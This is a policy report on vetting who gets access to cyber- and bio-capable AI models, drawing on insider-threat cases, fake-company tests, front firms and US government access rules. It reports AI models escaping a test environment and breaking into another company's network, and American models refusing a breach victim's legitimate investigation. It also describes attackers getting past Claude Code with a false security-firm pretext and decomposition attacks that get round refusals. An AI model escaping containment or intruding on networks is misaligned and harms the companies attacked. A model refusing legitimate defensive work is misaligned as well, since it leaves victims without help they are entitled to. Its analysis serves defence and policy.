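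Williams would have looked like an excellent candidate for individual clearance because he had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, and came from a close US ally. Checks on his finances might not have raised suspicion. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, he earned more than $775,000 in 2024, so buying a $1.5 million house would not have seemed strange. His lawyer and family blamed burnout, depression and money worries, while prosecutors blamed greed. His wife had noticed the strain and urged him to step back from work, but his employer may not have known about it.

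Trenchant's controls failed. Williams could view all activity and data on the secure network, including the hacking tools. He first contacted the broker in April 2022, but Trenchant learned of a leak only in October 2024, when the FBI told the company that some of its products had reached a foreign broker, and it made Williams general manager that same month.

Williams then oversaw the company's inquiry into the leak. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* reports that the investigator working under him concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly gone online. Trenchant also fired a developer it reportedly suspected of stealing exploits. The developer denied it, and prosecutors later said that Williams had stood by while a subordinate took the blame. Williams sold another tool for $500,000 in June 2025,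 while the FBI was investigating.

Two fairly ordinary controls might have exposed him earlier or limited the damage. Someone outside his chain of command, perhaps at L3Harris, could have reviewed the access logs and run the inquiry. The company could also have asked why one executive needed access to every tool it made.

AI access programs create a similar role. The administrator of an approved company chooses the users and is probably the first person the developer contacts about suspicious activity. An administrator who is misusing the model would then receive the warning about their own activity. A developer could require a second contact whom the administrator does not manage, such as the company's general counsel, and send serious alerts to both.

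### The incident responders who joined the attackers

Companies hit by ransomware, which locks their files until they pay, often hire specialists to contain the attack and negotiate with the criminals. From April 2023, the criminal group BlackCat paid one such negotiator, Angelo Martino, to reveal the negotiating positions of five of his employer's clients, so that it could demand as much as each would pay (U.S. Department of Justice, *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims*).

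Martino also conspired with two other security professionals, Kevin Martin and Ryan Goldberg, to attack other companies themselves. Security Affairs' *Two US cybersecurity experts sentenced in ransomware case, third awaits July ruling* lists five targets, including a doctor's office, a drone manufacturer and a medical device company. Only the device company paid a ransom, about $1.2 million. The attackers caused a leak of patient data from the doctor's office, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

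All three pleaded guilty to conspiring to interfere with commerce through extortion. Goldberg and Martin received four years each in spring 2026, and Martino received 70 months in July. By then the authorities had seized $10 million in assets from him.

Martin and Martino worked for DigitalMint, which denied any misconduct, dismissed both men and cooperated with investigators. Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia. Martin joined DigitalMint after the conspiracy had begun, so a background check at hiring would have had to uncover a crime that nobody had yet reported. Skills tests would, if anything, have helped all three get hired, since they were good at their jobs.

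Their employers' logs might not have recorded much about the attacks either. The men got the ransomware and the extortion platform from BlackCat in return for 20% of any ransom, and the Justice Department's account doesn't suggest that they used their employers' systems to break into the five companies. Selling clients' secrets was different, because Martino learned those secrets at work. His employer could have limited how many people knew the most a client would pay, but a negotiator probably had to know.

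The case also shows a weakness in the two-person rule, under which one approved person can't carry out a sensitive task without another. An AI developer could apply the rule by requiring a second tester to confirm each request to build an exploit. This might well have stopped Williams, who seems to have acted alone, but Martin and Martino could have approved each other's requests. Choosing the second person from another team, or from the client whose systems the firm is testing, would make collusion harder.

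### Fictitious companies with real licenses

GAO, the federal auditor, has repeatedly set up fake companies to test how easily an impostor could get radioactive material. Hospitals and factories use the material, but terrorists could spread it with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most states issue licenses to buy it, so GAO's tests show directly how well organizational licensing works against deception.

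In 2007, GAO investigators obtained a genuine license to buy radioactive material for a company that existed only on paper. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) reports that they hardly had to leave their Washington office. They then altered the license to remove the limit on how much the company could buy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended licensing that June and, according to the same report, issued new guidance 11 days later that generally required officials to visit new applicants or meet them face to face.

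An independent panel later found that the investigators had used the NRC's published guidance to learn every step officials would take. The panel wanted the agency to remove details that could help a malicious applicant, according to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008). The NRC also began requiring fingerprints and criminal background checks for staff with access to larger quantities, which moved its licensing closer to a hybrid model.

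GAO's next test was harder for the impostors. Its investigators set up three companies and leased an empty space for each, without trying to make any look like a working business. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that officials who visited two of the sites became suspicious, and those companies got no license. The third got one because the official accepted its assurances. According to Exchange Monitor, it had promised to build facilities, hire qualified staff and construct secure storage once licensed. GAO then secured commitments from sellers for several smaller quantities that together would have reached a more dangerous category.

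Three attempts are too few to estimate how often site visits work, but they show that the result depends on the official who visits. An empty room should have been decisive evidence, and one of the three officials gave more weight to a promise.

In its most recent test, GAO forged licenses instead of applying for them. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* describes five shell companies with websites and counterfeit licenses, but no premises. Two sellers accepted the forgeries, while a third order failed because someone identified the license as fraudulent. GAO refused delivery of the material it had bought.

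GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) recommended that sellers check these licenses with the authority that issued them. The NRC agreed and drafted a rule, but in 2024 its commissioners split 2–2 and the rule failed. As of March 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

An AI developer is in much the same position as those sellers when an applicant sends it a certificate. It should check the certificate with the issuer instead of trusting a copy. It should also check whether small applicants share owners, addresses or payment details, because an impostor could otherwise collect several modest approvals that add up to much more access.

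Published requirements are a harder problem because a detailed list of evidence like Anthropic's helps honest firms prepare but also shows fake ones what to fabricate. A developer can publish what applicants must provide without revealing how it will verify the material. It could also vary those checks so that a rejected impostor learns less from trying again.

### FIN7's sham security firms

FIN7, a criminal group that stole more than 20 million payment card records in the United States, set up two cybersecurity companies. The first, Combi Security, had a phony website and no legitimate customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *High-level organizer of notorious hacking group FIN7 sentenced to ten years*. Fedir Hladyr joined the group through Combi, quickly realized the group was criminal, and stayed on as a manager. In 2021, a judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison.

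That year investigators exposed another FIN7 front, Bastion Secure. The Record's *Cybercrime gang sets up fake company to hire security experts* describes how the company advertised for programmers and system administrators on Russian job sites. The company interviewed applicants, gave them practice tasks and then assigned them to "test" a supposed customer. A partner of the security company Gemini Advisory, who had applied in order to investigate, received no document showing that the customer had agreed to the test.

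Gemini attributed the use of fake companies to cost. A security researcher in Russia earned roughly $800 to $1,200 a month, while a criminal hacker would expect a share of a ransom that could reach millions. The front also let workers deny knowing what they were part of. The Record reported that, according to his lawyer, one of them, Andrii Kolpakov, believed Combi was legitimate when he applied.

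Clearing individuals works poorly against a firm like this, because some of its recruits may be honest and the person who gives the orders doesn't have to apply. The developer has to find out who controls the company and whether its clients exist.

Anthropic's requirements for small testing firms would have caught a careless front of this kind. But requiring a year-old registration and two certified testers wouldn't have hindered FIN7 much, because it was patient and hired real professionals. Evidence of client work therefore provides most of the protection, but only if the reviewer contacts the client through details found independently, since a redacted document proves very little by itself.

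Desk checks can still catch some impostors with little effort. The Hacker News (2021) reported that Bastion Secure's website contained material copied from legitimate firms. A reviewer could have found the copying by searching for a few of the site's sentences. Copied paragraphs are probably becoming a less useful clue, though, now that anyone can have an AI model write original ones.

### Unauthorized use of restricted AI models

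The best-known AI case began in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A handful of people in a private online forum got access to the model and kept using it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group combined that person's access with leaked information about the company.

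Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a person familiar with the matter, who backed up their account with screenshots and a live demonstration, said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies. That worry about organizational licensing is reasonable, but the reported leak came through Anthropic's supplier, so stricter vetting of customers, whether individuals or companies, would not have prevented it. A developer needs to apply at least the same rules to its contractors as to its customers, including named users, narrow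 permissions and logs.

An earlier case involved an ordinary product that required no special approval. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were running defensive tests. A model can't verify such a claim from the conversation alone. Even a fairly weak check of the supposed firm would have provided more evidence than the attackers' word.

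There are no public figures on how many false applications the programs have rejected, how many they have mistakenly approved, or how many trusted accounts thieves have taken over. The absence of reported cases is weak evidence that the programs work, since the programs are new and a successful impostor would look like any other customer. Developers could publish yearly counts of rejected applications, revoked accounts and confirmed misuse without naming anyone.

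### How often insiders offend

Nobody has a reliable rate of insider misuse, and estimates depend heavily on what counts as misuse. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), a study for the Defense Department, counted 209 Americans involved in espionage or closely related crimes between 1947 and 2015. That is about three a year, or about one known offender per million clearance holders if roughly three million people held clearances in a typical year. Some of the 209 had no clearance, and nobody knows how many spies the government never caught.

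The select-agent program gives another rough limit. If 9,000 people had approved access in each of the past 20 years and none carried out an attack, the record would cover 180,000 person-years without one. For an event that has not occurred in a sample, a common statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper end of the 95% confidence range at three divided by the sample size, which here is one attack per 60,000 person-years. So even if a developer's 50,000 approved users were as trustworthy as the scientists, this record couldn't rule out almost one attacker a year among them.

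Fraud is probably a better comparison than bioterrorism for much of what could go wrong, because someone can misuse a cyber model from home, for money, and without killing anybody. Workplace fraud is common enough that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners gathered 1,921 cases for its 2024 report.

Research on insiders who were caught provides more information about warning signs, though it still can't show how many harmless people displayed the same signs. In 2005 Keeney and colleagues, working for the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, studied 49 cases in which insiders sabotaged computer systems. About 30% of the insiders had been arrested before. This is weak evidence for background checks, because Brame and colleagues estimated in 2012 that about 30% of all Americans have been arrested by the age of 23.

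The comparison is rough, since employers often screen out people with records and the saboteurs were not all young. Even so, a past arrest seems to be a poor predictor of sabotage. Behavior at work may be more informative, since about 80% of the saboteurs had worried others by how they acted before the attack. But the saboteurs were mostly disgruntled employees, and a calm, well-paid thief such as Williams may give colleagues much less to notice.

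Studies also disagree about how employers catch insiders. In the fraud examiners' cases, tips led to 43% of discoveries, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A 2012 study of fraud in US financial firms by Cummings and colleagues found that audits exposed about 41% of cases and specialized software only about 6%. Some of the difference comes from which cases were studied, since banks carry out more audits than most businesses. The software figure is also old, and an AI developer that stores every prompt can search far better material than a bank's fraud department could then.

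In the financial study, an average of 32 months passed between the start of a fraud and its discovery. Thirty months after Williams first contacted the broker, Trenchant learned that its tools had leaked. If an approval lasts for years without another check, the person holding it could easily begin and finish a crime before being reviewed again.

### Comparing the controls

The table sets out what each control does best and what could still get past it.

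| Control | Works best against | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | People with a record, and banned users who reapply | First offenders, and honest staff of a front |
| Reports from colleagues | Visible changes in someone's behavior | Private misuse, and managers who suppress complaints |
| Least privilege, meaning only the access a task requires | Large thefts and misuse outside the task | Misuse within the task |
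| Employer's logs | Misuse of a shared account | Managers who control the logs |
| Developer's logs | Misuse that the employer misses or hides | Work finished on another system |
| Site visits and calls to clients | Companies that exist only on paper | Working businesses with a hidden purpose |

Keeping two sets of logs is worthwhile because they fail for different reasons. If Williams had been stealing exploits written by a model instead of his company's own, he could have read Trenchant's logs but not the developer's.

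Customers with zero data retention lose some of that protection. Kovacs (2026) explains in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are meant to give these customers automated monitoring for misuse. How well the system protects against a dishonest manager will depend largely on who receives the alerts and whether the customer can delete the underlying records before anyone looks at them.

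Colleagues' reports take few resources to collect, but colleagues need somewhere to send them. An employee at Trenchant who suspected Williams would have had good reason not to tell the company's internal investigators. A developer could give every approved user a confidential way to report misuse directly to the developer, and explain it when they first log in. This would also have helped the honest recruits at Bastion Secure, whose only managers were criminals. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, so the developer would have to check them against its logs before suspending anyone.

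Least privilege limits the damage offenders can do while undetected, though it doesn't identify them. A tester who can use a model only against one client's systems can't use it to build and sell tools for attacking other organizations' systems. Least privilege is also one of the few controls that work equally well against an insider, a thief with a stolen account and a front company. The main difficulty is that a developer often can't tell from a piece of code which system it will be used to attack.

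Site visits are expensive, and many legitimate security firms work entirely from their employees' homes. For most applicants, a video call with the named testers and a phone call to a client would provide much of the same evidence. A developer could reserve visits for the highest tiers and for a random sample of the others.

### What each unit misses

Checking only individuals would miss a front company like Bastion Secure. Individual checks would work better after an offense like Martino's, because a ban on him by name would still apply if he moved from DigitalMint to another firm.

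Checking only organizations misses an insider at a respectable-looking company, especially if the insider is senior. Trenchant was a subsidiary of a large defense contractor with government customers, and would probably have passed any review of its legal status, clients and security policies. A developer that left the company to choose, supervise and investigate its users would have been relying on Williams to do so.

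Williams might have passed both parts of a hybrid scheme, and so might Ivins, depending on how seriously his employer took its assessment. More checks at entry would do little about a trusted person who changes later because of money, a grudge or illness. A developer can guard against such people better with narrow permissions and with logs that the user's own managers can't control.

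## Who is left out, and who decides

When a program rejects an honest applicant, usually only the applicant notices, whereas an attack by an approved impostor may make the news. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* gives some idea of what the rejected applicant loses. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than 10 times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Anthropic model. A small company would probably find fewer because it has less code and fewer people to check the results, but it also has fewer people who could find the flaws without the model.

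### Applicants without a well-known institution

If only organizations can apply, bug hunters who work alone get no access. Volunteers who maintain open-source software are slightly better off, because someone else may use the model on their behalf. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, or around 20 per project. Independent reviewers checked 1,752 of the more serious ones and confirmed over 90%. These reports are valuable, but a volunteer still has to understand each one, write a fix and test it, perhaps without the tool that found the flaw.

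A small firm can apply as an organization, but meeting the requirements costs it more per employee than it costs a large firm. If central logins, managed devices and an outside audit cost $30,000 in total, that is $6,000 per employee for a firm of five and $6 for a firm of 5,000. Real costs rise with size, so the gap would be narrower, but a five-person firm could still reasonably decide not to apply.

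Biology programs that depend on institutions also favor those the reviewer has heard of. A reviewer in San Francisco will recognize Harvard, but perhaps not a provincial laboratory in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which may be the first to see a new Ebola outbreak. Carter and Butchello make equitable access one of their framework's two central principles and want criteria that work for legitimate researchers "even under diverse circumstances". A developer that doesn't know a laboratory could ask the country's health ministry to confirm the basic facts about it.

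### Applicants who cannot show ID, or would rather not

An ID check probably causes more trouble for applicants whose document the verification software can't read, or whose passport shows a different name from their publications, than for applicants with no ID. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification, but many of them are children and very few are security researchers, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many applicants the check excludes.

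Location excludes people too. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Iran, among other countries, so someone who defends a hospital's network in Tehran cannot apply, however good their evidence.

Some researchers also have good reasons to stay anonymous. Many bug hunters publish under a pseudonym, and one who finds a flaw in their own government's surveillance software may fear arrest. Showing a passport creates a record that a court could demand or a thief could steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at one of its vendors might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users.

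A developer could have the verification company confirm that an applicant is a real person who isn't on a ban list, send back only a code, and delete the passport image. Someone would still have to keep the link between the code and the name, or investigators couldn't trace misuse. A researcher who doesn't trust anyone with that link might do better under organizational licensing, if a nonprofit that already knows them were willing to take responsibility for their work.

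### What applicants report

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many applicants it rejects or how long they actually wait, so most of the evidence comes from individual accounts. The most detailed is *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), by a German security blogger who applied in September, before Anthropic introduced its three tiers.

A classifier had stopped Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and switched the work to a weaker model, although van de Meer hadn't planned anything offensive. This had also happened a few times during work on a software crash. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one with text they didn't write.

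The application required a government photo ID, a description of the work and evidence that anyone could check. Van de Meer offered public profiles and the blog as evidence. Despite the interruptions, van de Meer thought it was right to restrict these capabilities.

This applicant had a technical blog dating back to 2003, which is unusually good evidence. A tester whose work is all under confidentiality agreements might be just as skilled and have nothing public to show. People who give up halfway through an application are also less likely to write about it.

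The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five Democratic senators, describes what may be the most damaging exclusion on record. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. According to the senators, the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help. Even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest cyber tier would be too slow for a company in that position. A developer could offer emergency access for a few days, limited to the victim's own systems, and complete the usual checks afterward.

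Developers could also measure their own mistakes with little extra work. A second reviewer could reconsider 200 randomly chosen rejections a year without seeing the first decision, and the developer could publish how often the two reviewers disagreed.

### The dispute over early access to Mythos

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations led to complaints that it was picking winners. The first partners included Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, as well as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. CyberScoop's sources said that two other security companies, Netskope and Rubrik, got access only when Anthropic expanded the program on June 2, eight weeks later. A vendor with early access could plausibly have gained an advantage by fixing flaws in its own products and learning to use the model while its competitors waited,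 but nobody seems to have measured this.

Anthropic restricted access because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Starting with widely used software also makes sense, because a patch to a browser protects millions of people who will never use the model. These are good reasons for a small first group, but they don't fully explain who was in it. Power, water, health care and communications were underrepresented until June. If Anthropic had chosen partners by how much the public depends on them, it would presumably have included more from these sectors from the start.

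Individuals got access to a Mythos model on October 6, six months after the first partners. This supports Anthropic's claim that the restriction was temporary. But the same firms may get a head start with each new model, and a few months can matter a great deal when models improve this quickly.

### The US government's trusted partners

Since June, the US government has also had a say in who gets access first. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", those with especially strong cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test.

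Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and their early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing them. Elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that agencies should help to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

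The order rules out using this part to create a mandatory license for new AI models. But 10 days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so developers had reason to take further requests seriously. On June 26, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to roughly 20 unnamed customers. OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

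Accounts differ on how much control officials have. O'Brien reports that the administration approved the customers, while OpenAI's announcement described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials received a list. In a July CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), one source said that developers would need explicit government approval for the partners in future releases. Another said that the White House would take charge of approving companies through Gold Eagle, the administration's new program for finding and fixing software flaws. A White House official replied that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

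Each account may be partly right, and the situation may have changed since. Anthropic's current rules for cyber work describe a joint review with the government only for the top tier, so officials probably don't approve every user. But a developer that has just seen a rival lose two products for more than two weeks may treat an official's preference as an instruction.

That ambiguity makes a rejection hard to challenge. A company left off the list would be complaining about a private developer's choice of customers, and the government could say it had only given advice. The executive order, by its own terms, creates no rights enforceable in court. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review, though a company could still raise constitutional objections.

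Companies that want to join also face uncertainty. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". WSGR Data Advisor's legal analysis *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warned that applicants might have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government. A community bank may lack the staff that a large bank has to negotiate such terms.

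Foreign governments depend on these decisions too. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration was keeping allies from using the strongest models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites press reports that by October the administration had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. Shutting out testers can also weaken security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators need more access as models become more sophisticated, because they help developers find security problems.

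### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026), although a White House official said many more companies were involved. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of an August preview. As of October 6, the text was still secret and two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

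In September, 28 groups from across the political spectrum, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, asked President Trump to release the White House AI framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that showing the framework only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. The harm to open-source developers may be smaller than the letter suggests, because the plan exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). A small company with a closed model seems worse off, since it might face a review without having seen the rules.

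The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the broader argument that the June export controls, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Its hypothetical example is an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The think tank firmly opposes the administration, and it offers no evidence that officials have favored anyone. But because the framework's membership and criteria are secret, outsiders couldn't detect any favoritism, and an honest administration couldn't prove it had been fair.

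The think tank accepts that a president may need the power to temporarily restrict a dangerous model. Some critics closer to the industry doubt that the restrictions were useful. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and found no risks that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned that limiting access could undercut the American lead in AI, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Excluding applicants harms them less, and protects the public less, if they can download a model that is nearly as good.

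Congress has several proposals to consider. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June and invited comments before introducing it, according to the law firm Haug Partners. The Center for American Progress names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the risks of frontier models and the government's power over them. Most of the debate is about when officials may restrict a model and how the developer can respond. The five senators, for example, asked about notice, deadlines and appeals for "affected companies", which seems to mean mainly developers. A hospital or researcher refused access to the model would need separate protections.

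### What a fair procedure would need

An applicant needs to know the criteria in advance, get a decision within a stated time, learn the reason for any rejection, and be able to appeal to a different reviewer. Older systems for controlling access provide more of these protections than the AI programs do, though they are usually slower.

| | Criteria | Time | Reasons and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
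| Anthropic's cyber program | Published lists of evidence, which don't guarantee approval | Targets of two days and two weeks for the lower tiers, none for the top tier | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion |
| US trusted partners | None in the June order | No deadline for applicants in the order | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| Security clearance for a contractor's employee | 13 published guidelines | Targets, but often months of waiting | Written reasons, a hearing and an appeal board |
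| Select-agent approval | Barred categories set out in law | Sometimes years for a new laboratory | A refused person can appeal |

OpenAI publishes its eligibility rules for Daybreak but also considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, something applicants can hardly judge for themselves. With a short explanation, the user who lost access after a technical error and then failed a second check could have corrected a mistake or stopped trying.

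People in the European Union may already have some protection. EU data protection law lets them contest certain significant decisions that a company fully automates, and ask for a person to intervene. It is unclear whether losing access to an AI model's cyber features is significant enough to count.

Appeals also let in some attackers who were initially rejected. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of whom are attackers posing as honest applicants, and the developer rejects eight of the attackers and 5% of the honest applicants, or about 500 people. If all of them appeal, and the second reviewer approves 80% of the honest applicants and one attacker, the appeals give access to about 400 more honest users and one more attacker.

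That is probably a good trade for basic penetration testing, but when the help is with modifying a pandemic virus, the harm from one more attacker could outweigh the harm from delaying any number of research projects. A developer could therefore offer rejected applicants a full appeal at the lower tiers, but let them reapply at the top tier only with new evidence.

### Would published criteria help impostors?

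They would help somewhat, as they helped the federal auditors who got a radioactive-materials license for a fake company. Even the 28 groups that asked for the White House framework accept that the government may need to withhold parts of it for national security.

Keeping the vetting criteria secret may hurt honest applicants more than malicious ones. A patient criminal group or intelligence service can apply many times under different names and work out the criteria from the results, while a scientist who applies once and is rejected without explanation learns almost nothing. Carter and Butchello want the criteria for legitimate users to be "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied", and it is hard for outsiders to check that criteria are applied consistently without knowing what they are.

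A developer can publish its criteria and still keep secret its verification methods, what it knows about particular front companies, and the patterns that trigger a closer look.

Explaining a rejection takes more care, because telling an impostor exactly which document failed shows them what to improve. The US no-fly list offers a possible compromise. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon held that the government's process for challenging a place on the list was constitutionally inadequate. When US citizens and permanent residents asked whether they were on the list, officials later began telling them, often with an unclassified summary of the reasons. A private developer has no constitutional duty to do this, but it could tell an applicant whether the problem was identity, evidence of work or security controls, and let an independent reviewer see the complete file.

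## Combining the two: designs compared on a worked example

A developer can combine vetting people and vetting institutions in several ways. The programs and proposals so far mostly fit one of five designs:

1. Individual credentials: each user applies alone, and the developer checks that person and nobody else.
2. An open license: the developer checks an organization, which then gives access to as many of its people as it likes.
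3. A capped license: the developer checks the organization and limits its number of users. The organization names each user, who must also pass a personal check.
4. Sponsorship: a licensed organization applies on behalf of an outsider, vets the person and the project, and supervises the work.
5. Portable credentials: one body checks a person and issues a digital credential that several developers accept.

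| Design | Who chooses the users | Who loses access after misuse | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual credentials | Developer | The person | The person |
| Open license | Organization | The organization, or whomever it removes | The organization, if its contract or the law requires it |
| Capped license | Organization, from people who pass the check | The user, and the organization if it was at fault | The same |
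| Sponsorship | Sponsor | The outsider, and possibly the sponsor | The sponsor, if its contract covers outsiders |
| Portable credentials | Each developer, from people with a credential | The person, at every developer that honors the ban | The person |

For organizations, Anthropic's Defense Access resembles an open license and its Red Team Access resembles a capped one, except that the employer does the personal checks.

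### Matching the check to the content

A developer can also use different designs for different subjects. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting a model's answers into categories by risk and attaching a check to each. In the paper's biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, instructions for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When an answer falls into a restricted category, the system looks up the user's credentials. If the user lacks the required one, the system can refuse and tell the user which check to complete. If the category is uncertain, the system can log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it.

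The proposal is partly a defense against decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a harmful question into several that look harmless. A model that refuses to explain how to hide a virus from the immune system may still answer a series of textbook questions that provide much of the same information. Under Wybitul's system, the attacker would need a real certificate to get those answers, however they worded the questions.

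Some honest users would lose answers they get today. The paper's examples of restricted questions include which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize, which an immunology student could easily ask. Wybitul estimates that even a badly calibrated system that demanded a check for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of all queries. But those queries presumably come mostly from people who study pathogens, so the burden on them could be heavy even if the overall share is low. The proposal is more convincing for questions that models already refuse, because a check there can only give honest users more than they get now.

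Sorting the answers reliably is difficult too. Ordinary classifiers can sort them, but they are often weaker than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wybitul suggests storing restricted knowledge in separate modules inside the model that work only for authorized users, though this idea is still theoretical. An attacker who kept a module from activating to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge in it.

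### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 1,000 organizations have 75 users each, or 75,000 in total, and one user in 10,000 would misuse the access within a year. That gives 7.5 expected misusers. If personal checks exclude 30% of them, 5.25 remain. If supervision by employers stops half of those, about 2.6 people a year succeed:

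expected misuses = users × misuse rate × share who pass the personal check × share whom supervision misses

75,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6

The example also includes 20,000 people who work alone. We assume that one in 5,000 of them would misuse access, twice the rate for employees, because an impostor may find it easier to pose as a freelancer than to get hired. That gives 4 expected misusers, or 2.8 after the same personal checks, with no employer to stop those who remain. The lone users would cause slightly more misuse than the employees, although there are only about a quarter as many.

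The same assumptions give a rough figure for each design:

| Design | Users | Expected misuses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual credentials for employees and lone users | 95,000 | 8.1 |
| Open license, 75 users per organization | 75,000 | 3.8 |
| Open license, 300 users per organization | 300,000 | 15.0 |
| Capped license, 75 users per organization | 75,000 | 2.6 |
| Capped license, plus 5,000 sponsored outsiders | 80,000 | 3.2 |

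In the table, the assumed share of misusers that supervision stops is zero under individual credentials, because the employer has no role in the program. The share is a quarter for sponsored outsiders and half for a sponsor's own staff, because the sponsor sees less of the outsiders.

In this example, the cap matters much more than the personal check. Cutting each organization from 300 users to 75 prevents about 11 misuses a year, and checking the remaining users prevents about one more. This result depends on the extra 225 people being as risky as the first 75. They might be less risky if they rarely used the model, but then they would also need it less.

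For help with a pandemic virus, 2.6 misuses a year would be intolerable. Suppose the developer will accept only 0.01 expected misuses a year, or roughly a 1% chance of one. Each user in a capped organization adds 0.000035 to the expected total (1/10,000 × 0.7 × 0.5), so the developer could approve about 285 people, or fewer than four teams of 75. If all the users worked alone, it could approve only 71.

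These limits depend heavily on the misuse rate. At one in 1,000, the developer could approve 28 employees, and at one in 100,000 it could approve more than 2,800. The evidence on insiders doesn't establish the rate to within a factor of 10, so a developer can't calculate a safe number of users with any confidence. Still, a capability this dangerous should have hundreds of users at most, unless the developer has good reason to think that misuse is much rarer or its checks are much better.

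Wybitul's categories would help here. The same developer could give 75,000 people ordinary penetration-testing help and offer help with designing viral variants to only 285, instead of setting one limit for every capability.

### When failures come together

The calculation assumes that each user decides independently whether to misuse the model. But if one of the 1,000 organizations were a front like Bastion Secure, all 75 of its users would be working for attackers, and neither personal checks nor supervision would help much. That mistaken approval could add 75 misusers to the 2.6. They might all be working on a single attack, so the harm wouldn't necessarily be 75 times that of one misuser, but reliably spotting fronts would still help far more than slightly improving personal checks.

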